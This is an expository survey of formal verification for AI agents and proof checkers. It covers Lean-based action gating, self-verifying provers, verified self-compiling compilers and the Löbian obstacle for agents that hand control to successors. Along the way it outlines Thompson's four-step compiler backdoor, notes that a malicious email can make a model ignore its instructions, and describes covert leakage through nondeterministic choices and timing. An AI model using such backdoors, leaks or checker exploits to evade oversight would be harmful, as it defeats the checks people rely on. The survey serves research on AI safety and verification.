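Lean4Agent (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) verifies an agent's workflow, a plan made up of steps, branches and loops. Each step has preconditions, which must hold before it starts, and postconditions, which it should make true. A language model writes these conditions from the step's instructions.

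The system works in three layers. The first checks the structure, for example that no step reads an unwritten variable. The second uses Lean to prove that each step's preconditions follow from what earlier steps established. If one step lists hotels with names and ratings, and the next must choose the cheapest, the proof fails because no earlier step provides prices.

The second layer depends on an assumption, called LLMExec, that if a step's preconditions hold, the language model can carry out the step so that its postconditions hold. Lean therefore proves that the plan's steps would fit together if the model carried out each one correctly, but not that the model will do so.

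The third layer looks for steps where the assumption failed. After a run, Lean checks the conditions it can evaluate, and Python programs check others, such as whether a web link works. If a condition exists only in ordinary language, a language model judges whether the step met it, and no derivation supports that verdict.

Wang and colleagues tested the system with five language models on 50 hard software-engineering problems and 100 questions about AI papers. Workflows that passed verification did better than those that failed, by 14.80% on the software problems and 9.07% on the questions, or 11.94% on average. LeanEvolve, a method that uses the diagnosis of failed runs to rewrite the workflow, improved results on the software problems by another 7.47% on average.

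These results suggest that the conditions catch real planning mistakes. The experiments didn't set out to measure whether the agent's actions are safe, so the results aren't evidence of safety. The experiments also compared different workflows, so the ones that passed may have been better in ways unrelated to the proofs. Still, Lean4Agent has experimental results for working agents, which neither Proof-Carrying Contracts nor the Lean-Agent Protocol yet offers.

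The difference in assumptions matters more than the shared use of Lean. If a malicious email causes the model to ignore its instructions, LLMExec is false and the proof about the workflow no longer guarantees anything about the outcome, but the Airlock's guarantee would be unaffected.

### Certificates for pipelines and cryptographic certificates

*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes a Lean library for certifying claims about systems built from language models. The library has 22 types of certificate and compiles in about 10 seconds once Lean's mathematical library is ready. A script of under 100 lines runs Lean's "#print axioms" command to list the axioms each result depends on.

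The audit covers 46 definitions and theorems. Of these, 17 use no axioms, and the other 29 rest on listed axioms or on assumptions declared in the code. None contains "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. The declared assumptions include mathematical facts not yet proved, the security of cryptographic methods, and five "oracles", which stand for things Lean can't establish, such as whether one text paraphrases another.

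The audit makes it easy to see which parts of a conclusion are derived and which rest on judgement. If a certificate depends on the paraphrase oracle, its user knows that the conclusion is only as reliable as whatever judged the two texts to mean the same. But an axiom listing can't show whether that judgement was right.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, proposes a more compact kind of evidence. A policy first becomes a logical formula, and the formula becomes a calculation with polynomials in which 0 means true and any positive number means false:

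- "a = b" becomes (a − b)².
- "φ and ψ" becomes the sum of their values, which is 0 only if both are 0.
- "φ or ψ" becomes the product, which is 0 if either is 0.

For example, let the consulate have code number 3 and the embassy have 7. "The recipient x is the consulate or the embassy" becomes (x − 3)²(x − 7)². This is 0 for x = 3 and x = 7, but 16 for x = 5.

The encoding can also require the steps of a calculation. In Gabbay's example, a table of powers, each entry must point to the earlier result it depends on. A table containing only 2² = 4 fails, although the equation is true, because the entry for 2¹ = 2 is missing. The agent therefore needs evidence for a result as well as the right answer.

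The agent keeps the table and sends a short cryptographic proof that it has one for which the calculation gives 0. The recipient can check the proof without repeating the work. The designer can also choose to keep private details hidden, so that a company could, for example, show that a payment was within its budget without revealing the budget.

The recipient thus accepts that suitable evidence exists without seeing it. Löb's theorem doesn't limit this kind of acceptance, because the recipient doesn't rely on a theory proving its own soundness. The recipient relies on an ordinary mathematical proof that the polynomials match the formula, and on cryptographers' arguments that a cheat would almost certainly fail to produce a valid short proof. This is relative trust, and the trusted base now includes the security of the cryptography. Gabbay presents the design as a high-level proposal and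 lists questions about specification, auditing and deployment that anyone building a full implementation would have to answer.

The word "proof" in a system's name isn't enough to place it in any of these groups. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a 2026 design called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, in which the "proof" is a bundle of records such as approval receipts and stated assumptions. These records help people find out later who approved what, but a system that acts on them accepts actions without a derivation.

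| Design | What it accepts | On what ground | What the checker examines | Who vouches for soundness | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof-Carrying Contracts | One tool call | A derivation, plus any expert verdicts | The agent's proof | People, as a stated assumption | Theorems formalised in Lean, practical testing still to come |
| Lean-Agent Protocol | One tool call | A derivation from rules that a model translated | A proof the gateway finds | People who trust Lean | Plan, code and demonstration, no test results |
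| Lean4Agent | A workflow, then its completed steps | A derivation that assumes the model does each step, then checks and a model's verdict | The proof about the workflow | People who trust Lean | Tested on 150 tasks with five models |
| Pipeline certificates | Claims about a language-model system | Derivations, some resting on oracles | The proof and its list of axioms | People who trust Lean and the declared assumptions | 22 certificate types compiled |
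| Cryptographic certificates | One action | A short proof that evidence exists | The short proof, not the evidence | Mathematicians and cryptographers | High-level proposal |

### Why Löb's theorem does not stop these agents

When the agency's agent books a hotel, its obligation concerns money, ratings and the passport, and does not involve what Lean can prove. The agent supplies a proof for that call, and the Airlock checks all of it before acting. This is explicit-proof acceptance, and the agent never has to show that its own reasoning is sound.

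The first of the seven assumptions is soundness, meaning that whatever the checker accepts is true. This is a general reflection principle for Lean, and if Lean is consistent, it can't prove this principle.

Ciliberto and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving soundness as an assumption for people to assess. Running several independent checkers and requiring all of them to accept can make that assumption safer. Like the wallet, the Airlock doesn't need a proof of the assumption to work.

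None of the assumptions is about how the agent reasons. So if the agency replaced the agent with a newer model during the trip, or the agent rewrote itself, the family wouldn't need a new safety proof as long as the new agent stayed isolated and the Airlock still checked every call.

If a tool gave the card details to a second agent that would make any payment it had proved in Lean to be within budget, the first agent would face the same obstacle as the agent that wanted to hand its wallet to a successor. Ciliberto and colleagues leave subcontracts and agents that share resources to a second paper.

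## Judging proof checkers and compilers that verify themselves

The Airlock's first assumption is that its proof checker is sound, and people make a similar assumption for the other systems described so far. But a checker is a program, so people can prove theorems about it, even using the proof assistant it belongs to. Whether Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out depends on which theorem they are trying to prove.

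Carneiro (2019), in *Metamath Zero*, traces untrustworthy results to two sources, the logic and its implementation. For a checker that implements a theory T, this suggests two theorems:

- Faithfulness: if the checker accepts d as a derivation of φ, then T has a derivation of φ.
- Soundness: if T has a derivation of φ, then φ is true.

T can prove that its own checker is faithful, because faithfulness is a claim about what a program does. Soundness includes the reflection principle for every φ, so T cannot prove its own soundness if it is consistent.

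### Harrison's two versions of HOL Light

HOL Light is a proof assistant for higher-order logic with a kernel of only about 400 lines. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), its creator, John Harrison, modelled the kernel inside HOL Light and proved that whatever it derives is true under a set-theoretic interpretation. This is soundness, so he could not use exactly the theory he was verifying. He did it in two ways:

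- Standard HOL Light proves that HOL Light without its axiom of infinity is consistent.
- HOL Light with one extra axiom proves that standard HOL Light is consistent.

The versions differ in the size of the sets they need. In higher-order logic, each type of object corresponds to a set. The type of truth values has 2 elements. There are 4 functions from truth values to truth values, and 16 functions from those 4 to truth values. Without the axiom of infinity, every type can be finite like these. The collection of all these sets is infinite, but standard HOL Light can construct it.

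The axiom of infinity adds an infinite type, from which function types produce larger and larger infinite sets. HOL Light can construct each of these sets but not a single collection that contains them all. The extra axiom supplies a type big enough to hold them all.

Both results justify only relative trust, because each proof uses a stronger theory than the one it verifies. They are still useful to someone who already believes in infinite sets but worries about mistakes in the rules, such as a substitution that confuses two variables, because such a mistake would have blocked both proofs. Harrison left out the mechanism for adding definitions, and he verified a detailed model of the kernel rather than the code that runs.

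### Milawa's chain of checkers

Jared Davis built the proof assistant Milawa for his 2009 doctoral thesis, *A self-verifying theorem prover*. Its core checker accepts only very small steps, which makes proofs extremely long, so Davis wrote a series of more capable checkers, each of which accepts in one step what would take many steps in the earlier ones.

Before a user can switch Milawa to a new checker, the current one must accept a proof that if the new checker accepts a proof of φ, then the core checker would accept some proof of φ. This statement links provability in one system to provability in another, not to the truth of φ, so Löb's theorem doesn't prevent Milawa from proving it.

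After the switch, however, Milawa uses φ without anyone producing the core proof. Like Weaver's machine that may act on a proof of "A is provable", Milawa cannot prove in its own theory that doing so is safe in general.

Milawa's method needs a theory that proves a derivation exists only when one does, and consistency doesn't guarantee this. The first section described a consistent theory whose extra axiom is that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. That theory proves that every sentence has a derivation in it. A checker that used it to approve new checkers as Milawa does would approve one that accepts everything, including 0 = S0.

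A 2015 proof in a separate proof assistant, HOL4, supplied the missing assurance that Milawa is sound. It covers Milawa's logic, switching mechanism and runtime, down to machine code. Anyone relying on the proof has to trust HOL4 and the description of the processor that the proof uses.

### CakeML and Candle

CakeML is a version of the programming language ML, and its developers verified its compiler in the theorem prover HOL4. In *Specifying verified x86 software from scratch*, Carneiro (2019) considered CakeML the project that had come farthest towards a verified theorem prover, because its compiler can compile itself and HOL4 is written in ML.

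Candle, which Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell presented in 2022, is a version of HOL Light that runs on CakeML. Its main theorem is that every fact the machine-code program exports is valid in higher-order logic. The theorem covers definitions and the code that runs, which were the two gaps in Harrison's work. The proof is done in HOL4, which has essentially the same logic as HOL Light, so it has to assume a large enough universe of sets, much as Harrison added an axiom.

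### Carneiro's objection

Carneiro points out that if a prover that verifies itself has a bug, someone may exploit the bug to prove that the prover has none. If prover A proves prover B correct, he writes, A must be trusted "even if A = B".

Suppose a checker has a bug that makes it accept any file longer than a million lines. Someone could write "this checker accepts only valid derivations" and add a million lines of nonsense, and the checker would accept the file as a proof of that false claim, just as an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency.

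Carneiro nevertheless thinks that self-verification provides "a much greater correctness guarantee". Someone who honestly attempts the proof has to go through the checker's code case by case, and will normally get stuck at the bug. The bug could mislead them only if it also affected how the checker handles the proof steps that hide it. This is unlikely to happen by accident, but more likely if an AI prover is searching for the proof.

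Self-verification can also shrink the trusted base. Carneiro recommends making the part that people must trust small enough to inspect. Checking the proof with an independent kernel helps too.

### Metamath Zero

Metamath Zero is Carneiro's attempt to build a small verifier and have it check a proof that its own binary, the machine code that runs, is correct. He wanted users to have to trust only the binary and the statement of the correctness theorem. They would not need to trust the compiler that produced the binary, because the theorem would be about the binary itself.

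A user writes proofs with a separate, untrusted program, which produces a binary proof file. The verifier compares this file with a readable file of axioms and theorem statements. The verifier runs as its own process because, in a language like C++, a fault anywhere in a program can corrupt the proof-checking kernel. It therefore depends on the operating system to keep other programs out of its memory.

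The theory is Peano arithmetic, which Carneiro defined, along with some basic tools, in 311 lines. He described the x86-64 processor's instructions in another 1,095 lines, and the program's file format, input and output in 237. He could also have verified the processor's logic gates, but then the proof would have held for only one chip design, and manufacturers keep most designs secret.

The intended theorem is faithfulness, which Peano arithmetic can in principle prove. The verifier checked a library of over 34,000 proofs in about 195 milliseconds. But its correctness proof was still in progress in 2019, and there is no clear evidence that anyone has finished it since.

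AI may make this kind of work easier. Goertzel (2026), in *AI-written Metamath verifier take II*, reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex helped complete Carneiro's unfinished Lean verifier for the older Metamath language. Goertzel calls it "plausibly correct" and believes it follows the Metamath book. Lean can check the proofs, but people have to compare the formal specification with the book.

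### Lean4Lean

Lean4Lean, the checker for Lean written in Lean, is a complete program, but its correctness proof is far from finished. In Lean, each proposition is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so the kernel checks a proof by checking its type. Carneiro has written Lean's typing rules as a formal definition and wants to prove that the program is faithful, meaning that it follows those rules.

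A separate goal is to prove that the rules are sound. In 2019 Carneiro gave an informal proof that Lean is consistent if standard set theory remains consistent when any finite number of inaccessible cardinals is assumed to exist. These are sets so large that standard set theory cannot prove they exist. Lean has since gained features that this proof doesn't directly cover. By Gödel's theorem, formalising a full soundness proof in Lean would require assuming something Lean cannot prove.

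The same limit affects the seemingly technical question of whether the checker always finishes. Carneiro explains that a proof in Lean that it does would probably be strong enough to imply Lean's soundness. In any case, researchers have found Lean expressions on which checking would run forever, so Lean4Lean stops with an error after 1,000 nested calls of certain functions. That depth is enough for the whole mathematical library.

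Much of the remaining difficulty concerns unique typing, the property that any two types of the same expression are equal under Lean's rules. Carneiro believed he had proved it in 2019, but found an error. The proof assigned levels to typing derivations and assumed that substituting a level-3 expression into a level-2 one gives level 3, the larger of the two, when it can give level 5, their sum. The soundness argument can avoid unique typing, but the proof that the checker follows the rules needs it in some form.

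The 2026 version of the work proves parts of the kernel correct but still lacks a full account of inductive types, which Lean uses to define whole numbers, lists and the like. In January, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean* (2026), a conference talk announcement from POPL, confirmed that nobody had formalised the soundness proof. In September, *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (2026) reported that work on key properties of Lean's full type theory was continuing.

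The verification of Lean4Lean has already exposed a soundness bug, which has since been fixed. However, Lean4Lean is less useful for double-checking a proof than a checker written from scratch, because it derives directly from the official C++ kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, according to its description on Reservoir, Lean's package index. Because the two are so similar, a proof about Lean4Lean would also be good evidence about the official kernel.

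Testing gives a different kind of evidence. In late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public comparison of Lean checkers, showed that Lean4Lean rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the Arena's test suite, but also 7 of the 150 valid ones. Rejecting a valid proof is inconvenient, but much less serious than accepting a false theorem.

The arena also includes con-leche, one of the two checkers with soundness proofs that the Lean community cited when it endorsed the Riemann Hypothesis proof. It accepted no invalid proofs, but gave no verdict on 3 of the invalid proofs and 6 of the valid ones. One of the valid tests is also called "con-leche" and presumably contains the checker's own library. Con-leche's acceptance of this test would, by itself, be open to Carneiro's objection, but the official kernel and nanoda accept it too, which is considerably stronger evidence.

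| Project | Theorem | Theory used | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harrison's HOL Light | The kernel's rules are sound | HOL Light, for a weaker version, and a stronger HOL Light, for the standard one | Definitions, and the match between the model and the real code |
| Milawa | Each new checker accepts only what the core could prove | Milawa's own, with soundness proved later in HOL4 | HOL4's correctness and its description of the processor |
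| Candle | Every exported fact is valid | HOL4, assuming a large universe of sets | That assumption, HOL4's correctness and its description of the processor |
| Metamath Zero | The binary accepts only what follows from the stated axioms | Peano arithmetic | The theorem itself, in the published accounts |
| Lean4Lean | Parts of the checker follow Lean's typing rules | Lean | The other parts, unique typing, inductive types and the soundness of the rules |

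### Proof by verified computation

Milawa's better checkers save work by accepting larger steps. A simpler way is to prove a decision procedure correct once and then run it on each suitable question.

Suppose someone often has to prove equations such as (a + b) + (c + a) = a + (a + (b + c)). An ordinary derivation swaps and regroups the terms one step at a time. A program called "same" could instead count how often each variable occurs on each side and answer "yes" if the counts match. In this example, both sides contain a twice, b once and c once.

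The theorem to prove is that, for any two sums e and e′, if same(e, e′) returns "yes", then e and e′ are equal for all values of their variables. The proof is by induction on how sums are built. The proof of any particular equation then consists of the theorem and one run of the program. For a sum with 1,000 variables, this could replace thousands of steps.

*Type Safety via Hoare Logic with Separation and Pure Types* (2026) proves in Lean that a type checker is sound, meaning that any program the checker accepts has a valid typing derivation. Users can then run the checker instead of writing a separate proof for each program.

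Programmers call this method "proof by reflection", which is easily confused with the reflection principle. The theorem's condition is that a program returned "yes", which the kernel can confirm by running the program. The method does not require inferring that a statement is true because a proof of it exists, so Löb's theorem is irrelevant.

The method works for sums because the theory can define the value of every sum, but it does not extend to everything the theory can express. Alfred Tarski proved that a consistent theory of this kind cannot define truth for all its own sentences, so it cannot express the claim that a procedure answers "yes" only to true sentences. It can express the claim that the procedure answers "yes" only to provable sentences, but inferring a sentence from its provability requires the reflection principle.

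The method also has practical limits. The kernel has to run the program itself, or else the compiler becomes part of the trusted base. Carneiro notes that such proofs are fairly rare in Lean, partly because its kernel does not run them very efficiently.

### A compiler that compiles itself

A theorem about programs can provide a guarantee for all future versions of a compiler. In the 2026 essay *Safe Recursive Self-Improvement with Verified Compilers*, Chlipala suggests studying safe self-improvement this way. A compiler is a program that takes a program as input and produces a program as output. If it is written in the language it compiles, its correctness theorem applies to its own source code.

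Let c be that source code, and let m(s) be the output of machine code m when it runs on a source program s. Machine code "implements" a source program if it gives the output the source program prescribes for every input. Machine code m is a "correct compiler" if m(s) implements s for every source program s.

The developers have to prove two things. One is that any machine code that implements c is a correct compiler. The other is that the first version, m₀, is a correct compiler. The compiler then compiles its own source again and again, so that m₁ = m₀(c), m₂ = m₁(c) and so on. Each step of the induction goes as follows:

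1. mₙ is a correct compiler, by assumption.
2. mₙ(c) implements c, from line 1 with c in place of s.
3. mₙ₊₁ implements c, because mₙ₊₁ is mₙ(c).
4. mₙ₊₁ is a correct compiler, from line 3 and the theorem about c.

Since m₀ is correct, every later version is too. An ordinary theory can prove this for infinitely many versions before anyone has seen them. As with CompCert's theorem, no step of the proof involves provability, because the new versions only translate programs and never act on what they can prove.

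If c prescribes exactly one output for each input, the improvement stops at m₂. Both m₁ and m₂ implement c, so they produce the same output when they compile c, and m₃ is identical to m₂. The compiler can keep improving only if c allows more than one output for an input. For example, it might search for an hour and keep the fastest correct code it finds. A version that runs twice as fast could examine twice as many candidates in that hour. The four lines still hold if "implements" means giving any output that the source program allows.

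Verified compilers rarely compile themselves. CakeML is the best-known one that can. CompCert cannot, because it compiles C but is written in Coq's language.

### Thompson's hidden backdoor

The induction needs m₀ to be correct, and reading its source code isn't enough to establish this. Ken Thompson explained why in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker wants a backdoor in a login program:

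1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that it adds the backdoor whenever it compiles the login program.
2. The attacker also makes the compiler recognise its own source and add both changes whenever it compiles itself.
3. The attacker compiles this source and installs the resulting compiler everywhere.
4. The attacker restores the original source.

Neither the login program's source nor the compiler's source now contains anything suspicious, but every new compiler inherits the backdoor because an infected one compiles it. A proof that the clean source describes a correct compiler would be valid but give no protection, because m₀ doesn't implement that source.

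The remedy is to prove a theorem about the machine code itself. CakeML's developers did this by running the compiler on its own source inside HOL4, so that each step of the translation was part of a proof. The result still depends on trusting the compiler that produced their copy of HOL4. This is Carneiro's objection, and it is why he wanted Metamath Zero's theorem to be about a small binary.

### Chlipala's challenge and two gaps in the theorem

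Chlipala's challenge is to build a verified compiler that compiles itself and uses large-scale parallel computing to search for better code. He chose compilers partly because there is a real incentive to improve them, since they produce the code that runs AI systems and better ones would reduce the need for data centres. Earlier verified compilers did little of this kind of search and used little parallelism. The essay proposes the problem but doesn't report a compiler that solves it.

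The induction preserves only what the theorem covers, and Chlipala names two things that a theorem about outputs can miss. One is nondeterminism, the freedom to choose among several allowed outputs. His example is an email server that may list an employee's messages in any order. A malicious server could choose the order based on what is in the boss's inbox and still satisfy the specification.

A compiler needs this freedom to find better code, so it can leak information in the same way. Suppose a company's server compiles confidential programs for many customers. It could compile one customer's "x + x" as an addition or as a doubling, depending on one bit of another customer's program. Both translations are correct, but a thousand such choices could reveal a thousand bits.

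The other gap is side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing. The email server might always return the same list but take longer when the boss has more messages. Even if the total time is the same, the timing of its writes to memory may differ, and a spy's program on the same machine may be able to detect the difference.

Chlipala suggests defining a menu of fully determined behaviours, each known to be safe, and letting the system pick one without using secret information, so that it "gets to surprise us exactly once". He reports that his group has used a similar approach to prove that compilers add no timing leaks. The developers of a self-compiling compiler would have to include this property in the theorem and prove it along with correctness. The idea is promising for timing leaks, where researchers can define the menu precisely. Chlipala also mentions a menu of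 behaviours that respect human rights, but nearly all the work on that remains to be done.

### When a new version needs a new proof

So far the compiler's source c has stayed the same. Now suppose the compiler may replace c with new source c′ that contains an optimisation nobody had thought of. The theorem about c doesn't cover c′, so somebody has to prove D(c′), the statement that any machine code implementing c′ is a correct compiler.

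Having a checker examine a derivation of D(c′) before each replacement is explicit-proof acceptance. After ten replacements, the ten derivations and the original argument together form a proof in T that the tenth version is correct.

The difficulty arises if T must prove in advance that every version this rule admits will be correct. The rule admits c′ when D(c′) has a derivation, so T would have to prove that D(c′) is true whenever it is provable. A version of CompCert that applied any optimisation it could prove correct would face the same obstacle.

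A verified decision procedure offers a compromise. The compiler could adopt any new rule for rearranging sums that the program "same" approves. Because T has already proved that these approvals are correct, T can still guarantee every future version in advance. The drawback is that the compiler has to reject good optimisations of any other kind, however convincing their proofs are.

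## Judging agents that must prove their successors trustworthy

When an agent that acts on proofs tries to hand control to a similar agent, it faces the same problem as a compiler that adopts any source code it can prove correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft paper for MIRI, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. Tiling agents build successors similar to themselves, which build similar successors in turn, the way identical tiles cover a floor.

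### The derivation that fails

Suppose a program controls the gates of a dam. Its goal, G, is that the water never rises above the top of the dam. It reasons in a theory T that describes the river, the gates and the program itself. It takes an action a only after proving a → G in T, which means that taking action a achieves the goal.

Someone now offers a successor that has a faster planner but follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Handing over the gates is an action like any other, so the old program needs a derivation of h → G, where h stands for the handover. The old program can't list what the successor will do, because a better planner is meant to find plans that the old program would miss. It must base the derivation on the rule the successor follows. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this requirement the Vingean principle, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

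Let b be any action open to the successor, and let "b" also stand for the statement that the successor takes it. The argument would go like this:

1. h → the successor takes some action b. (Leaving the gates alone counts as an action.)
2. b → □(b → G), for every b, because the successor's code blocks any action without a derivation.
3. h → for some b, both b and □(b → G), from lines 1 and 2.
4. □(b → G) → (b → G), for every b.
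5. h → for some b, both b and b → G, from lines 3 and 4.
6. h → G, from line 5.

Line 4 is the reflection principle for b → G. By Löb's theorem, T proves it for a particular b only if T proves b → G. The old program would therefore need to prove separately, for every action the successor could take, that the action achieves the goal. One of those actions is keeping all the gates shut during a flood. Nobody would want T to prove that this is safe, because the successor could then act on the proof.

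This is the Löbian obstacle. People who believe that T is sound can use line 4 to see that the handover is safe, but the program can't, so it rejects a successor that its designers would accept.

*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, by Fallenstein and Soares, describes a more practical agent design. A suggester, which can be highly intelligent and need not be reliable, proposes an action along with a proof that its expected utility is at least that of a default action. A small verifier checks the proof. If the proof fails, the agent takes the default action, such as doing nothing. The agent should therefore never do worse than the default, provided that T's theorems are true.

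A successor of the same design would pass if T could prove that the handover works as described, that the new default is at least as good as the old one, and that whatever the successor proves is true. The first two are ordinary facts about the world and the code. The third repeats line 4, and if T could prove it, then by Löb's theorem T would also prove that the new default is no better than any other possible action.

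An agent faces this issue even if it never changes its own code. Opening one gate keeps the water down today, but next week's water level depends on what the same program decides then. Fallenstein and Soares therefore treat leaving the code unchanged as a handover to an identical successor.

### Repairs that permit too much

One way to loosen the rule for acting fails because it permits every action. Let ψ(a) mean "a achieves the goal, or there is a derivation of ψ(a)", and let the agent take any action for which it proves ψ(a). This rule seems to require a proof, at some depth, that the action is safe, but □ψ(a) → ψ(a) follows trivially from the definition. By Löb's theorem, T therefore proves ψ(a) for every action, so the agent could shut all the gates in a flood.

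Another approach is to ignore the word "provable", so that a statement permits an action if the same statement with "provable" deleted would permit it. Weaver shows why this fails. Peano arithmetic proves that if its own consistency is provable, then 0 = S0 is provable. Deleting both uses of "provable" leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = S0", which is false.

The most direct repair is to add line 4 as an axiom, which in effect assumes that future versions can be trusted. Self-reference allows a theory to include an axiom about itself, and with this axiom the failed derivation succeeds. However, the resulting theory is inconsistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

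Fallenstein and Soares give an example of what goes wrong that doesn't look like logic at all. An agent wants a button pressed and doesn't care when. It can press the button now or wait, and if it waits it will face exactly the same choice a moment later. It reasons as follows:

1. Suppose I wait. Next time, I will either press the button or wait again.
2. If I press it, the button gets pressed.
3. If I wait again, I will have done so because I proved that the button gets pressed anyway.
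4. Whatever I prove is true, so in that case too the button gets pressed.
5. The button gets pressed either way, so I may wait.

The agent waits, goes through the same five-line argument a moment later, and waits again, so it never presses the button. This is the procrastination paradox. Only line 4 of the argument uses the axiom of trust.

An agent that reasons in ordinary set theory doesn't have line 4, so it can't prove that waiting is as good as pressing the button. It falls back on its default, which in this example is to press. The same obstacle that blocks a harmless handover at the dam prevents endless postponement here. Any repair has to permit the handover without permitting the postponement, and this has turned out to be hard.

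### Weaker and weaker theories

The simplest working repair is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be standard set theory. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can prove that a successor using T₆ will act only on true conclusions. These theories are all consistent if set theory with an inaccessible cardinal added is consistent, which is a common assumption.

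The agent can hand over seven times before it reaches T₀, where it can't justify another change. Starting at a higher level doesn't help much, because continuing to operate also counts as a handover. An agent that started at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ and made one decision a second would run out of levels in less than twelve days. Logicians can extend the series to infinite levels, but every descent from an infinite level still reaches the bottom in finitely many steps.

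The theories also get weaker. For example, T₇ proves that T₆ is consistent, which T₆ itself does not prove. An agent that is supposed to be improving itself could therefore prove less with each successor.

### Series that never run out

Numbering the theories upwards, so that T₀ proves T₁ sound, T₁ proves T₂ sound and so on, would avoid running out of theories, but it is inconsistent if done naively. If all the theories have the same form, adding one to every index turns a derivation in T₀ into a derivation in T₁. A T₀ that proves T₁ sound therefore also proves itself sound, which Löb's theorem rules out for any consistent theory.

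Yudkowsky and Herreshoff block this step by making the axiom of Tₙ conditional: if the number n does not code a derivation of a contradiction in set theory, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. For each particular n, a calculation confirms that the condition holds (if set theory is consistent), so Tₙ can conclude that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. But T₀ can't prove that the condition holds for every n at once, which the trick of adding one to every index would require.

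This works, and T₀ is consistent, but it proves something that practically no mathematician believes. T₀ can still prove that a contradiction would follow if every n met the condition. It therefore proves that some n fails, which means that set theory is inconsistent. An agent that used T₀ could prove that the plan "search for a contradiction in set theory, then open the gates" eventually opens the gates, so it could again postpone opening them forever.

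Their other construction, parametric polymorphism, adds a symbol κ for a whole number that the theory leaves unspecified. Under a new axiom, if κ is above zero and φ has a derivation, then φ is true with κ − 1 in place of κ. At the dam, the goal becomes "no flood for κ days", which is trivially met if κ is zero. If κ is above zero and the successor acts only after proving that there will be no flood for κ days, the old program can conclude that there will be none for κ − 1 days after the handover. Adding the day of the handover makes κ days, so the old program's own criterion is also met.

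The theory is consistent because κ can be any number. With κ = 0, the new axiom is trivially true. If every axiom is true with κ = 5, then everything the theory proves is true with κ = 5, which makes the new axiom true with κ = 6. Someone outside the theory can repeat this argument for every number and conclude that the dam never floods. The agent can't conclude this, because it has proved only that there will be no flood for a number of days it can't specify. It is unclear what such an agent would take κ to mean, or how a designer should express an ordinary goal in terms of κ.

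Fallenstein later found an infinite series of theories that prove only true statements, which removes the false theorem about set theory. Each theory Tₙ proves that every Π₁ sentence provable in Tₙ₊₁ is true. A Π₁ sentence says that every number passes some bounded test. "At every hour, the water is below the top" is Π₁ if a computer can work out the water level. The argument for waiting fails because "The button gets pressed at some time" is not Π₁.

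Fallenstein and Soares sketch how an agent could compare plans using only sentences of this kind. Later rewards have to count for less, so that the total stays finite. Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and the default earns a full reward at the first step and nothing afterwards, for a total of 1/2. A plan that never earns anything could still catch up after the first step, because the remaining weights add up to 1/2. After the second step only 1/4 remains, so it can no longer catch up. If a plan is worse than the default, there is always some step by which this is certain. A plan is therefore at least as good as the default if no such step exists, and the claim that none exists is a Π₁ sentence.

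This seems to be the least restrictive repair that lets the agent hand over to successors indefinitely. It needs an environment that a computer can simulate in principle and a goal that fits the required form. Fallenstein and Soares still describe a fully satisfying solution as an open problem.

### Weaver's assertible statements

Weaver keeps "provable" unchanged and introduces a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. His axioms allow the step from A to "A is assertible". They also allow the step from "each A(n) is assertible" to "it is assertible that A(n) holds for every n". No axiom allows the step from "A is assertible" back to A.

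One more axiom states that the theory's main axioms are assertible. The theory can then prove, by a line-by-line argument over derivations, that all its theorems are assertible. It also proves that its own consistency is assertible. Löb's theorem does not forbid this, because the theory can't infer that a statement is true from its being assertible.

The designer then adds a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". This rule covers the cases that were missed when the designer let a machine act on "A is provable". A machine that has proved "A, or A is provable" can now act, since A is assertible in either case.

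This approach has two drawbacks. First, the agent has to give up the principle that every statement is either true or not true when it reasons about assertibility. Otherwise, a sentence that denies its own assertibility would lead to a proof that a contradiction is assertible. Second, the rule for acting depends on the soundness of the underlying theory. Weaver proves that if this theory is sound, the enlarged one never proves a false arithmetical sentence or proves that such a sentence is assertible. Consistency isn't enough, because if he starts from Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, the enlarged theory proves that 0 = S0 is assertible.

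The rule helps with an assistant that reports theorems, but it doesn't by itself cover a successor that acts. Weaver's practical suggestion is to keep the successor from acting. At the dam, the new planner would look for proofs while the old program continued to operate the gates. A machine that rewrites itself might have to leave some parts of its code unchanged. The acting part would then never improve, though that may not matter much for something as simple as opening a gate.

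For successors that do act, Weaver weakens the goal. The agent has to prove that it is assertible that it is assertible (and so on, κ₁ times) that G is achieved, rather than prove outright that its action achieves G. Its successor needs κ₂ layers, one fewer, and each later handover removes another. No ordinary whole number can decrease forever, but any single derivation involves only finitely many agents, and ordinary numbers are enough for those, so the infinite list of conditions is consistent. Weaver suggests thinking of κ₁ as "some unspecified very large number". He admits that the solution is nonstandard and doubts that a standard one exists for the problem as posed.

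### Botworld, the attempt to build one

The most serious attempt to build such an agent was made in a proof assistant. The slides *Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describe an agent for Botworld, a grid world whose robots can build, inspect, reprogram and destroy one another. The task was to write a robot that could turn itself into a different robot of the same suggester-verifier design, with a checked proof that the new one was safe. "Safe" might mean that a certain other robot survives.

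They used model polymorphism, which is related to the descending series. The theory at level κ + 1 proves that whatever level κ proves is true, where κ is a variable rather than a fixed number. They took the machinery from earlier work that modelled HOL inside HOL.

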